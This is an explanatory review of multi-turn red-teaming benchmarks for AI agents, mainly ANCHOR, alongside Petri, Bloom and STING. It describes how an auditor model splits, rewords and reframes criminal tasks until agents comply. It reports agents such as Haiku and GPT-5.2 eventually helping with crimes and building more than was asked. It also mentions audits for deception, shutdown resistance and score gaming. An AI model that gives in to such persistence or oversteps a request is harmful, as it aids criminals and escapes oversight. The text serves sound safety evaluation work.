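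If the agent refused the whole task earlier in the same session, that request is still in its context when the user asks for a part, so it can no longer treat the part as an ordinary request from a stranger. The earlier request doesn't prove bad intent, because honest users also rephrase after a mistaken refusal, but it is much stronger evidence of bad intent than the part alone. A malicious user can remove it from the agent's context by opening a new session, and then only a safeguard that connects the two sessions could use it.

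## How an automated auditor plays a persistent malicious user

A researcher could spend hours on each task playing a persistent malicious user by hand. In ANCHOR, Song and Qi instead use a language model as the user, which plans how to pursue a crime and keeps trying when the agent refuses. A second model simulates the outside services that the agent uses, and a third scores the session.

### Crimes from court records

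Song and Qi based their harmful tasks on real court cases, whereas many earlier tests use tasks that researchers or language models made up. They searched CourtListener, a public database of more than 10 million US court records, for opinions (the documents in which courts explain their decisions) under 450 sections of the federal criminal code. The search returned 5,770 opinions, and a language model summarised each one as a scenario and a specific harmful act by the defendant. In one case from their conference slides, the defendant falsified a fund's records to hide trading losses and diverted a $133,000 startup investment to cover the shortfall.

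An agent on a computer couldn't have helped with every crime, so the pair classified each case by whether the defendant would have had time to use a computer and whether a computer would have been instrumental. This left 2,296 cases. Court summaries also contain words such as "fraud" that reveal a request is malicious, so another model rewrote tasks in the more neutral language that a real user might choose. The paper reports 978 rewritten tasks and doesn't explain what happened to the other 1,318 cases.

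Because rewording a task can change it, three judge models from different companies (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) checked whether each new version still called for the same actions and whether those actions would still break the same section of the law. A task passed if at least two judges approved it, and 836 passed. Qwen3-235B had also done the rewriting, but the other two judges could outvote it.

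Song and Qi summarise the whole process with a yield of 14.5%, which is 836 divided by 5,770. That figure combines three steps:

| Step | Cases or tasks left | Share kept from the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions retrieved | 5,770 | – |
| Judged computer-assistable | 2,296 | 39.8% |
| Rewritten | 978 | 42.6% |
| Validated by the judges | 836 | 85.5% |

Only the last step tests the quality of the rewriting, and most of the tasks that reached the judges passed. The first step filtered out cases that involved the wrong kind of crime, and the drop at the second step is unexplained. The 14.5% yield therefore doesn't measure quality. If the researchers had rewritten all 2,296 cases and the same share had passed, the yield would have been 34% with no improvement in quality. The 14.5% is still useful for planning, because it means that a finished task takes about seven opinions.

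The researchers reviewed 30 validated tasks themselves and found 4 whose steps weren't explicitly illegal. All 4 had passed the judges' legal check, so the judges were probably more lenient than the researchers. With a sample of only 30, the share of all 836 tasks that keep the illegal intent could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. None of the 30 was completely harmless, though, and the 4 milder ones would still have helped someone commit the original crime.

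These doubts apply only to the single-message tests, because those use the rewritten tasks. ANCHOR's direct requests are therefore already somewhat reframed. The auditor agent works from the original scenarios, and all 30 that were reviewed described plainly illegal acts.

The multi-turn sessions may have tested something larger than the crimes in the court records. In the slides, the task card for the $133,000 case includes a further goal for the auditor, to find ways of causing a billion-dollar loss or more than a thousand deaths. Nothing of that size happened in the case as the card describes it, and the paper's description of the auditor doesn't mention such a goal. Song and Qi show only this one card, so other tasks may not have had the same addition. If they did, some of the scale of what the agents built came from the auditor's instructions.

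### The auditor's loop

As a harmless example, suppose the auditor plays the student with the forbidden programming assignment. It starts by writing a private to-do list, perhaps with separate items for reading the data, doing the calculation and finishing the submission. It words one item as an instruction and sends it to the target agent, which can't see the list. The agent then works as it would for any user and leaves its files in the project folder.

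The auditor can read but not change those files and the agent's full trajectory, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's closing message. If the code does what the item required, the auditor marks the item as done and moves on to the next. If the agent refuses, perhaps because it has found the course rules in the folder, the software restores the folder to its last good state and the auditor tries another approach. If that fails too, the auditor records the failure and chooses again from five options, which Song and Qi call self-revision, task decomposition, subagent rewriting, multi-turn framing and global replanning.

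The auditor makes this choice itself, based on the refusal and the record of what has already failed. That record starts over once an item is complete. A fixed script that sent the same five messages to every agent would be much easier to build but wouldn't be persistent in the sense used here.

ANCHOR restores the folder using Git, a program programmers use to save successive versions of their work. Song and Qi took the idea from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool in which one model audits another. In Petri, going back also erases the target's memory of what it refused. Git saves files rather than conversations, and the ANCHOR paper doesn't specify whether the agent also forgets the refusal. An agent might do well if it remembers the refusal and badly if it doesn't, since remembering can make it warier of the requests that follow.

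Long sessions often run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, which is more than the auditor's context window can hold. ANCHOR cuts the history into chunks, summarises them and repeats this until the result fits within 10,000 tokens. The auditor may lose details this way, so it could be less consistent than a person who kept good notes.

### Emulated applications and five judges

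The target agent writes real files and runs real commands, but its email, web browser, spreadsheets, databases and cloud services are emulated by a language model that generates their replies. If the agent sends an email, the emulator can report that the message has gone out, but nobody receives it. The agent reaches these applications through MCP, as it would in an office. The emulation approach comes from ToolEmu, a test system that Ruan and colleagues published in 2024.

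OpenClaw needed more precautions because it comes with a working browser and can connect to other devices, for example to take pictures or record a screen. Song and Qi ran each OpenClaw agent in an isolated container that could reach only two services on the internet, both of which supply language models. They put the emulator in a separate container so that the agent couldn't tamper with it.

The agent doesn't receive the user's personal files at the start of a session. It has to decide what it needs and request it from a helper program. In one version of the test, the auditor also prepares a workplace in advance, with standing project instructions, ordinary-looking documents and what appear to be a company's internal applications. This makes the test harder to recognise.

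Emulating applications protects the public, but it probably also removes obstacles. A real bank might block a transfer and a real email provider might suspend the account, whereas an emulator can report success. The sessions are therefore better evidence of what an agent is willing to do than of whether the crime would work. Song and Qi contrast ANCHOR with Petri by saying that ANCHOR's agents take real actions in a live environment, but only the files and commands are real, and the applications are emulated.

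All five judges the paper lists for the finished sessions are the same model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. The researchers chose it because it ranked first on RewardBench 2, a test of models that grade other models' answers, and because it can read a million tokens at once. Three of the judges produce the refusal verdicts, helpfulness grades and activity labels described earlier.

The fourth judge scores "execution autonomy", or how far the agent went beyond what the auditor asked for, from 0 to 100. Song and Qi gave one real session a score of 50 and had the judge compare every other session with it. In that session, the auditor asked for a secure money transfer, and the agent built an entire cryptocurrency payment system instead of using an existing service.

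The fifth judge rates catastrophic risk on a seven-level scale from 10 to 100. It considers only how much damage the agent's artifacts could do if someone used and maintained them, not how wicked the crime is. For example, a program can send spam to millions of people, even though spam may look less serious than assault.

The five judges are not fully independent, because a single prompt produces both the refusal verdict and the helpfulness grade. If the model misreads a session, both are likely to be wrong. The definition of refusal is also strict. In their slides, Song and Qi describe it as avoiding meaningful assistance across all turns, with technical failures not counted. An agent that refused nine items and did useful work on the tenth would therefore count as having complied.

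### When the auditor refuses

Most language models make poor auditors because developers train them to refuse what the auditor has to do. Song and Qi tried an unmodified Qwen3-235B in the role on 10 cases, and it refused to write a harmful plan in all 10. They therefore trained a version of the model to play the malicious user, and the auditor completed all 10 tasks with it.

A refusal by the auditor can look like good behaviour by the target. If the auditor won't write the plan, the target never receives a harmful request, produces nothing harmful and may get an excellent safety score. To catch this, Petri's judge also scores the audit itself, according to *Petri Concepts*, a guide by Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the tool. The judge flags sessions in which the auditor didn't carry out a valid scenario or the conversation kept repeating itself. The guide advises users to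 check these scores before trusting the rest.

A model that agrees to play a malicious user can still do it badly. Early Petri auditors often gave up after one refusal, or repeated similar requests with increasing pressure, which typically led to more refusals. Anthropic rewrote the auditor's instructions so that it would go back sooner and try something different, but still describes the balance as imperfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro also mistook itself for the target about 10% of the time when it was the auditor.

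The auditors also didn't write like people. Anthropic had told them to use lower case and careless punctuation when they played a human user, but they used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people did in a large collection of real chats, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. A target could work out from such clues that it was being tested, and might then behave better than it would with a real user. These figures describe Petri's auditors from 2025. ANCHOR's auditor may have different habits, but the paper doesn't compare its messages with human writing in this way.

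### Petri and Bloom, then and now

ANCHOR has the same basic design as Petri, in which an auditor talks to a target and a judge reads the transcript. A researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a short paragraph that describes a situation to test. The auditor turns it into a conversation by writing the target's background instructions, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools the target calls. The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try a different approach. It retains a record of the earlier attempts, so it can compare how the target responds to several approaches from the same starting point. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with 111 seed instructions and tried them on 14 models.

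Petri is mainly meant to find misbehaviour that nobody asked for, such as a model deceiving its user or switching off a monitoring system. Anthropic treated browbeating by the auditor as a fault because it was interested in these behaviours only when they arose naturally, and a model that lies only after a dozen attempts to make it lie may not be very deceptive. In an audit with a malicious user, the pressure is part of what the researchers want to test, because an agent that gives in after a dozen attempts has still helped a criminal.

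The two aims overlap. Petri also measures cooperation with human misuse, and in one of its published seeds the auditor tries to get help planning a murder. But malicious users are a small part of Petri's broad survey.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for measuring how often one chosen behaviour occurs. A model interprets the researcher's description of the behaviour and invents scenarios that might bring it out. Another agent acts out these scenarios with the target, and a judge scores each run from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of runs that score at least 7. The original Bloom never rolled a conversation back, so it tried many different situations once each instead of trying one situation in many ways.

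Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours at the launch. Three were unprompted: self-preservation, a bias in the model's own favour, and going along with a user's delusions. The fourth, sabotage on instruction, is closer to misuse. Bloom's agents could also refuse to carry out their tasks. Partly to prevent such refusals, the tool passes its initial explanation of the behaviour, including why it matters scientifically, to the later stages.

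Both tools have changed since then. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January, along with measures to make the tests harder for a model to recognise. In May, Anthropic released version 3.0 and at the same time handed the project to Meridian Labs (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). Anthropic wanted the tool to be independent of any AI developer so that others would see its results as neutral. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version has more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions and allows 30 turns per conversation by default.

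Bloom now runs on Petri's auditor and judge. The main remaining difference is that researchers write the scenarios for Petri, while Bloom generates them from a description of a behaviour. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* lists more than 20 built-in behaviours, including sycophancy, data theft and vulnerability to prompt injection.

The most important change for command-line agents is an add-on called Dish, which means Petri can now test agents as well as models. A standard Petri audit tests a model in an environment the auditor makes up. In Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the model runs inside the real Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI, with that product's own instructions and tools. The auditor still intercepts most tool calls and invents the results, so those commands don't actually run, whereas in ANCHOR they do.

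| Tool | What it looks for | Source of the scenarios | What is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | Help for a persistent criminal | Court opinions | Harness, files and commands |
| Petri | Mostly unprompted misbehaviour | Seeds that a researcher writes | The model |
| Petri Dish | The same, in coding agents | Seeds that a researcher writes | Harness and tool definitions |
| Bloom | How often one behaviour occurs | A description of the behaviour | The model |

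Dish's default seeds cover models that game their scoring, copy themselves elsewhere, resist shutdown, undermine oversight, sabotage work or give in to a user who insists on falsehoods. None covers a user who wants to commit a crime. A researcher could write a seed that does, but would need an auditor that follows it.

It isn't clear how much the extra realism changes the results. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. This raised the "realism win rate", which reflects how hard it is to tell an audit from real use, from 4.6% to 32.8%, but didn't significantly change how often the models gamed their scoring. An artificial-looking test can therefore still be useful, at least for that behaviour. Refusals might be more sensitive to realism, since models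 may refuse more often when a request looks like a safety test.

### Releasing the auditor

An auditor that can get agents to help with crimes would also be useful to criminals. Song and Qi present ANCHOR as a framework for testing safety and announce its public release. In their impact statement, they list the auditor model among the tools developers could use, and acknowledge that people could repurpose its strategies to get around safeguards. They argue that publication lets developers find and fix specific weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

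This is a good defence of publishing the tasks, the judges and the results. The court records are already public, and a criminal gains little from a list of old crimes or a scoring guide. Even the five ways of responding to a refusal, stated in general terms, would probably occur to a stubborn person.

The trained auditor is harder to defend, because it can supply the skill and patience that a would-be criminal lacks. It also refuses less often than the unmodified model, which wouldn't plan any of the 10 crimes. Anyone who obtained the trained version would have a more willing planner, even without a target agent to use it on.

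The defence also depends on developers acting faster than criminals. A general tendency to give in to persistent users is likely to take longer to remove than a single software bug, which a company can often fix with an update. Removing it may also mean refusing more honest people who rephrase a request. For the five open models in the study, a fix would reach only people who chose to download a new version. The impact statement doesn't mention any advance warning to the makers of the eight models.

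Releasing Petri involved less risk because researchers can run it with ordinary commercial models as auditors, and those models still refuse some requests. Meridian Labs warns users that model providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests. Someone who ran a trained auditor on their own hardware would avoid both obstacles on the auditor's side, but if the target was a commercial agent, its provider could still notice the requests and close the account.

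One compromise would be to publish everything except the trained model, and to give that only to developers and vetted researchers, much as Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. This would make the findings harder to check. ANCHOR's main claim, that all eight models eventually complied, depends on how good the auditor is. If outsiders repeated the test with a weaker auditor and got more refusals, they couldn't tell whether the original result was wrong or their auditor was worse. Still, a few independent groups with access would be enough to check the claim, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

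## What command-line agents did as the pressure rose

Song and Qi tested eight models at four levels of pressure. At the lowest level, the user directly requested a harmful task, already divided into subtasks, in one message and never wrote again. A file listed the criteria for finished work, and the agent could keep working until it met them.

At the next two levels the agent still received one message, but an auditor model had reworded the task first. Song and Qi used two auditor models, the second of which had more training for the job. At the highest level the agent faced the full auditor agent over many turns. These were the refusal rates:

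| Model | Direct request | Reworded by first auditor model | Reworded by second auditor model | Auditor agent, many turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 96% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62% | – | – | 0% |
| Three large open models | 55–72% | 23–44% | 2–9% | 0% |
| Two small open models | 16–39% | – | 2–9% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 5% | – | – | 0% |

The 2–9% range covers all five open models together, and a dash means the paper's text doesn't state the rate. Haiku ran in Claude Code and the other seven models ran in an adapted Gemini-CLI, so the harness may account for some of Haiku's lead.

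The models' refusal rates fell to zero in different ways. Gemini-3-Flash usually complied with a direct request. The large open models refused more than half of the direct requests but less than 10% of requests reworded in a single message, so most of the drop required no persistence. Haiku still refused 81% of the reworded requests. It complied with every request only when the auditor could split up the task and react to what the agent did.

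Haiku's perfect score on direct requests is consistent with Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, which reports harmless responses to 99.38% of single messages that broke the company's rules. In ANCHOR, GPT-5.2 complied with 38% of direct requests and with every multi-turn task. VentureBeat reports that the success rate of jailbreaks against GPT-5.2 also rose in a test by the company Promptfoo, from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% over several turns. The rates in the two tests probably differ because they used different requests and defined success differently.

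Even the levels with one reworded message involved some trial and error, because the auditor model wrote several drafts before sending one. The slides list Haiku 4.5 itself as a model the auditor tested drafts on. A person without such help would presumably have to send more messages to get the same result.

Song and Qi also ran the auditor agent on two scenarios of catastrophic harm, and Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 did the work the auditor requested in both.

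### Refusals on the way to zero

Under the judge's strict definition, an agent that objected a dozen times before helping has the same 0% refusal rate as one that never objected.

The number of turns separates the models better. The auditor needed an average of 3.9 to 4.7 turns for the five open models, and never more than 9. For Haiku, it needed an average of 19.7 turns, and 38 in the longest session. The paper gives no turn counts for GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-Flash.

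Turn counts include more than refusals, because the auditor needs at least one turn for each item on its to-do list. Four items take four turns even if the agent accepts everything. The open models' averages suggest that they refused little or nothing. Haiku probably refused many times, unless its lists were much longer. The paper doesn't report the length of the lists or the number of refusals per session.

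*MobileCybench* shows what fuller reporting could look like. *MobileCybench* (2026) tests whether agents can find security flaws in mobile apps. It has no malicious user, but the provider of the two Claude Code agents sometimes blocked their work, and the benchmark counts these blocks as refusals:

| Model in Claude Code | Refusals | Runs with a refusal | Runs that ended on a refusal | Runs with a refusal that still succeeded |
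|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Opus 5 | 56 | 42 | 31 | 7 |

With both models, about one run in six succeeded despite a refusal. ANCHOR does not report the same counts, so readers can't see how often each agent objected or what happened next. The *MobileCybench* counts are also incomplete, because they cover only runs with a surviving transcript.

The zeros also make it hard to compare harnesses. Song and Qi repeated the multi-turn test on six models in OpenClaw, and all six again had a refusal rate of 0%. This is good evidence that the result isn't specific to Gemini-CLI. But with every model at 0% in both harnesses, the refusal rate can't show whether one harness makes agents more compliant. Feng and colleagues, whose rates were well above zero and below 100%, found large differences between harnesses for the same model. Song and Qi repeated only the highest level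 of pressure in OpenClaw, so their results don't show how far refusals fell there from the direct request.

### Which parts of the auditor matter

Song and Qi tested what makes the auditor effective by removing one part at a time and running it on 10 cases against Haiku in Claude Code. They counted the tasks the agent fully completed, which is a stricter standard than counting the tasks it didn't refuse.

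| Auditor | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 of 10 | 8.3 |
| Without its special training | 0 of 10 | – |
| Without the set of strategies | 2 of 10 | 8.8 |
| Without the rewording step | 10 of 10 | 15.8 |

The auditor without special training refused to plan the crimes, so Haiku had nothing to accept or decline, and we can't learn anything about Haiku from that result.

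Without its five strategies for responding to a refusal, the auditor could still send messages but completed only 2 tasks. Ten cases is a small sample, but if the strategies made no difference, a split as uneven as 10 and 2 would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 experiments. Persistence seems to work mainly because the user changes the approach, which fits Anthropic's experience with Petri's early, more repetitive auditors.

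Removing the rewording step didn't change the number of tasks completed but nearly doubled the number of turns. The number of turns therefore depends on the auditor's skill as well as the agent's resistance, which makes it harder to grade agents by how much effort it takes to wear them down.

The complete auditor also needed an average of only 8.3 turns here, compared with 19.7 in the main test of the same model. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the 10 cases were among the 30 in the main test and Song and Qi counted turns the same way, the other 20 must have averaged about 25. That would mean some tasks are far harder to get past Haiku than others, so an average over 10 cases would depend heavily on which 10 the researchers chose.

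### The comparison with Petri

Song and Qi then compared ANCHOR with Petri, again using Haiku as the target. They added ANCHOR's features to Petri one after another:

| Auditing tool | Model playing the auditor | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Petri | Qwen3-235B | 78.6% |
| Petri with ANCHOR's tasks | Qwen3-235B | 96.6% |
| The same, with role-play instructions | Qwen3-235B | 85.7% |
| The same, with a stronger auditor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.6% |
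| ANCHOR | Specially trained Qwen3-235B | 0% |

None of the additions brought Petri below its original 78.6%. However, the order of the four Petri versions may not mean much, because with so few audits, several of the differences could be chance. None of the four percentages could come from exactly 30 audits, but all could come from somewhat smaller samples (28 refusals in 29 audits, for example, is 96.6%).

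The gap between Petri and ANCHOR is far too large for that. Song and Qi attribute it to the trained auditor model and the design of the auditor agent. The ablation supports their explanation, but the comparison can't separate those causes from a third, the target's environment. Haiku may have recognised Petri's invented environment as a test more easily than ANCHOR's real harness and files.

The Petri auditors may also have held back, which would make Haiku look safer than it is. Neither auditor had ANCHOR's special training, and Qwen3-235B wouldn't plan a crime without that training.

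*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave auditors extra material, including a codebase and transcripts from tests such as AgentHarm, and concludes that this context can also affect what they elicit. The figures of 78.6% and 0% therefore each describe Haiku with one particular auditor. The higher figure is more informative about risk, because it shows that the agent can be made to comply, while a refusal may only mean that the auditor wasn't good enough.

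### Work beyond the request

An agent that accepts a task may do more than the task requires, which is what the execution autonomy score measures. The session with the home-made payment system, which Song and Qi use as the reference score of 50 out of 100, wasn't a rare case. These are the shares of sessions that scored above 60:

| Model | Sessions above 60 |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 51% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 41% |
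| Qwen3-235B | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% |

Among the Qwen models, the share rises with size. But size can't explain why GLM-4.5 and MiMo-v2-Flash have much higher shares than Qwen3-235B, which is comparably large. Song and Qi describe those two as oriented towards agent work, and such models may have learned to finish whole projects without waiting for instructions.

The surroundings also matter. Haiku averaged 29.6 with the ordinary auditor agent and 55.2 when the auditor had also prepared a realistic workplace.

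Some of this extra work may not have been the agent's own idea. The judge's instructions suggest that the agent was told to begin with a comprehensive plan, which encourages additional steps. The judge also compares the agent's actions with the original task, so if the auditor enlarged the crime during a multi-turn session, an agent that only built what the auditor ordered could still receive a high score for initiative.

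The paper also reports no autonomy scores for harmless tasks to compare with these. An agent that builds too much for a criminal may build too much for every user. If so, the habit comes from how developers train agents to work, and teaching them to refuse more crimes wouldn't change it.

Another judge listed what the agents did after they accepted direct requests. Song and Qi sorted these activities into 222 categories of inherently harmful behaviour, such as producing fraudulent documents, and 788 categories of behaviour that is benign but facilitates harm, such as designing a database or organising files. The facilitating categories make up 78% of the total, but their share of the agents' actions may be different, because one category might cover a single action and another might cover hundreds.

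The distinction between the two kinds is also unclear. The facilitating kind includes groups for harvesting sensitive information and for deceptive financial documents, neither of which sounds benign. The paper describes a third label for safe conduct, but the judge's printed instructions list only the two harmful labels, so the judge might have labeled some activities as facilitating even though they served no harmful purpose.

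Even allowing for many such errors, much of what the agents did for these crimes was ordinary office and programming work. The agents could see the whole task, so nobody had hidden the plan by splitting it up. A safeguard that checked only single actions would have had trouble with these sessions too.

### How much 30 tasks can show

The single-message rates come from 300 tasks, and the zeros come from 30 of those tasks. If an agent would refuse to the end on a share p of all such tasks, the chance that it never does so in 30 independent tasks is (1 − p)³⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 0.095. Zero such refusals in 30 tasks are therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 9.5%.

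Pooling the eight models gives 240 sessions and an upper limit of about 1.2%. But the models apparently all faced the same 30 tasks, and a different 30 might include one that several models would refuse. GPT-5.2's rate is also zero only because the researchers corrected two verdicts by hand. Without those corrections, it would be 6.7%.

This uncertainty changes little for Haiku, because a model that refuses every direct request and then complies with nine tasks in ten under pressure still has a serious weakness. It matters much more for models that already refused very little. If Gemini-3-Flash refused 5% of tasks no matter how they were presented, it would have a 21% chance of refusing none of 30. An open model that refused 2% of reworded requests would have a 55% chance, and one that refused 9% would have a 6% chance. For these models, zero refusals at the end isn't clear evidence that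 a long session achieves more than one well-worded message.

The evidence that persistence has an effect therefore comes mainly from Haiku. GPT-5.2's rate also fell by more than chance would explain, but without its rates at the two middle levels, we can't tell how much of the drop came from rewording alone.

The tasks also took a different form at the highest level, because only the auditor agent started from the original scenarios. An ideal test would use the same 30 tasks in the same form at every level and change only the user's persistence. The choice of tasks can't explain Haiku's fall, because it refused all 300 direct requests and the 30 tasks came from that set.

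The auditor might have drifted towards something milder than the original crime and recorded success on that instead. This probably didn't happen often with Haiku, whose sessions averaged 98.6 out of 100 for help with the harmful task.

Repeated chances to slip are a poor explanation for why Haiku complied in all 30 sessions, even though each session gave it 20 turns. Haiku refused all 300 direct requests, which implies with 95% confidence that it complies with at most about 1% of them. At a 1% rate, a user who sent the same request 20 times would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. The auditor must therefore have gained something by splitting tasks, rewording them or adapting to the replies. The contribution of each is unknown because the auditor was free to combine them.

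### Later models

All eight models date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of ANCHOR on newer ones. The closest evidence comes from other tests. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models between April and June 2026, and found the same contrast between near-complete refusal in direct chat and full compliance in a long coding session. Talokar and colleagues also found, using AgentHarm's scenarios, that agents completed more of an illicit task over several turns than after a single prompt.

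Anthropic writes that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the end goal of a request earlier in a conversation than previous models did, for instance by asking what an artifact is for before starting on it. A malicious user can answer with a lie in a single message, but the agent can then compare later requests with that answer if the user stays in the same session.

Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat service improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, compared with the bare model. An agent running the model in another company's harness may lack those instructions, so the improvement might not carry over.

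Haiku 4.5 shows why developers' own test results need an outside check. Before its release, Anthropic tested it in automated conversations of up to 15 turns on subjects such as biological weapons and romance scams, and it failed 5% of the time or less in every category. Anthropic noted that the model had become better at recognising when a user drifted from a legitimate stated purpose. Anthropic's tests were only conversations, whereas ANCHOR gave Haiku files and tools, and the average ANCHOR session with Haiku was longer than Anthropic's longest test. A newer model could do as well in its developer's multi-turn tests and still give in to an auditor with more time and more varied approaches.

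## Resistance measured by the number of attempts

An agent that refuses 90% of independent attempts at a harmful task refuses ten in a row only about 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. A user who tries ten times would therefore succeed at least once about 65% of the time against an agent that looks fairly safe in a single-request test.

It therefore makes sense to measure how many attempts an agent withstands. This measure could also distinguish between agents with the same refusal rate, such as the eight in ANCHOR that all ended at 0%. But the arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, whereas in practice the outcome of one affects the next.

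### Attempts that depend on each other

Some tasks are harder to get past an agent than others, and retrying doesn't help on a task that the agent always refuses. If half the tasks had a 20% chance of success per attempt and the other half had none, the refusal rate would still be 90%, but making ten attempts at each task would succeed on only 45% of them.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that, in jailbreaking data, the chance that every attempt on a single prompt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected if attempts are independent. The average over many prompts usually falls much more slowly, because the prompts that still fail are the hard ones.

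The 65% figure is still right for a user who will accept the agent's help with any crime. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes attempts that each target a random task from repeated attempts at one task, and the simple arithmetic applies only to the random tasks. A provider with many malicious users can therefore expect one of them to succeed fairly soon, even if most never do.

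A refusal can also change how a model responds to the next attempt in the same conversation, but the effect depends on the model and the request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models for a critical opinion about a type of institution, either at the start of a conversation or just after the model had refused a more extreme version of the request. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time at the start and 65.8% of the time after refusing, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. These requests were for opinions rather than help with crimes, and the pattern didn't carry over to requests that the models had refused in public benchmarks. On those, no model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points.

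### How STING plays the user

Talokar and colleagues built their test, called STING, on AgentHarm's scenarios. It counts attempts without assuming that they are independent. Language models play four roles against the target agent:

- The strategist invents a harmless-looking persona and splits the harmful task into a plan of several phases.
- The attacker plays the persona and writes the messages, working on one phase at a time.
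- The refusal detector reads each response and decides whether the target refused.
- The phase-completion checker decides whether a response that wasn't a refusal achieved what the phase required.

Both judges explain their verdicts to the attacker, which then rewrites its request or moves on to the next phase. A plan succeeds only if the target completes every phase within ten turns. If it doesn't, STING starts the next plan with an empty conversation history, so the target has no record of its earlier refusals. STING stops at the first success or after ten plans, which allows up to 100 messages per prompt.

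STING's strategist writes all ten plans at once and has to make them different from one another. The attacker adapts while carrying out a plan, but later plans don't use anything learned from earlier ones. In this respect, STING is less persistent than ANCHOR's auditor, which can replan after a failure.

Gemini 3 Pro was the strategist, and Qwen3-Next played the other three roles. The targets were models using AgentHarm's imitation tools, so the results don't cover Claude Code or any other commercial harness.

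People checked some of the judges' verdicts in Urdu and Telugu. When the refusal detector reported a refusal, it was right 96% of the time, but it missed 29% of refusals. The completion checker still had to approve those missed responses before they counted as successes, and it made no false approvals in a sample of 56. A missed refusal therefore probably led to bad advice for the attacker rather than a false success.

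### Discovery curves, hazards and RMJD

Talokar and colleagues take their statistics from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. Instead of the time until a patient dies, they measure the number of plans tried until the agent first fails. The discovery function, Dis(s), is the probability that at least one of the first s plans succeeds. Its graph, called a discovery curve, can only stay level or rise.

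The hazard at plan s is the probability that this plan succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. If the hazard is the same for every plan, the attempts behave like the independent ones in the opening example. A hazard of 10% at every plan gives a Dis(10) of 65%.

Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, or RMJD, reduces the curve to one number by adding up Dis(s) over the whole budget of plans:

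RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(S), where S is the largest number of plans allowed.

Suppose two invented agents, A and B, each face up to five plans:

| Plan | A: Dis(s) | A: hazard | B: Dis(s) | B: hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 60% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 25% | 0.30 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 17% | 0.50 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.70 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0% | 0.80 | 33% |
| RMJD | 3.65 | | 2.40 | |

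Both agents have complied on 80% of tasks by the end, but A usually complies with the first plan. An attacker who stops at the first success would run an average of 2.15 plans per task against A and 3.4 against B. A's higher RMJD reflects this difference, while the final success rate alone would make the agents look equally safe.

The hazards show how an attacker's prospects change after failed attempts, which RMJD leaves out. A's hazard mostly falls, as it would if the attacker succeeded quickly on A's easy tasks and only the hard ones remained. B's hazard rises until the fourth plan. An attacker who has failed three times therefore has better prospects against B than against A, even though B has the better score.

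If all ten plans fail, the tester knows only that the task would take more than ten plans. Statisticians call such a result censored. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an unsafe output with a probability of one in a million, which a test with ten samples will almost never find. A low RMJD therefore reflects the budget of attempts as much as the agent's resistance.

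### Five agents and ten plans

The table below gives AgentHarm's harm scores. The last column, Dis(10), is the share of prompts on which at least one plan succeeded. GPT-5.1's harm scores against a single prompt and against STING are approximate.

| Target | Single prompt | STING, 5 plans | STING, 10 plans | X-Teaming, 5 plans | Some plan succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 27.0 | 85% |
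| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 15.1 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 13.8 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24 | 30 | 34 | 5.0 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 2.2 | 29% |

The paper's headline claim, that STING gets agents to complete up to 107.1% more of an illicit task, comes from Qwen3-Next, whose score rose from 35.1 to 72.7. That is close to the 79.2 it scored on AgentHarm's harmless tasks, so by the end it was completing nearly as much of the illicit tasks as it could.

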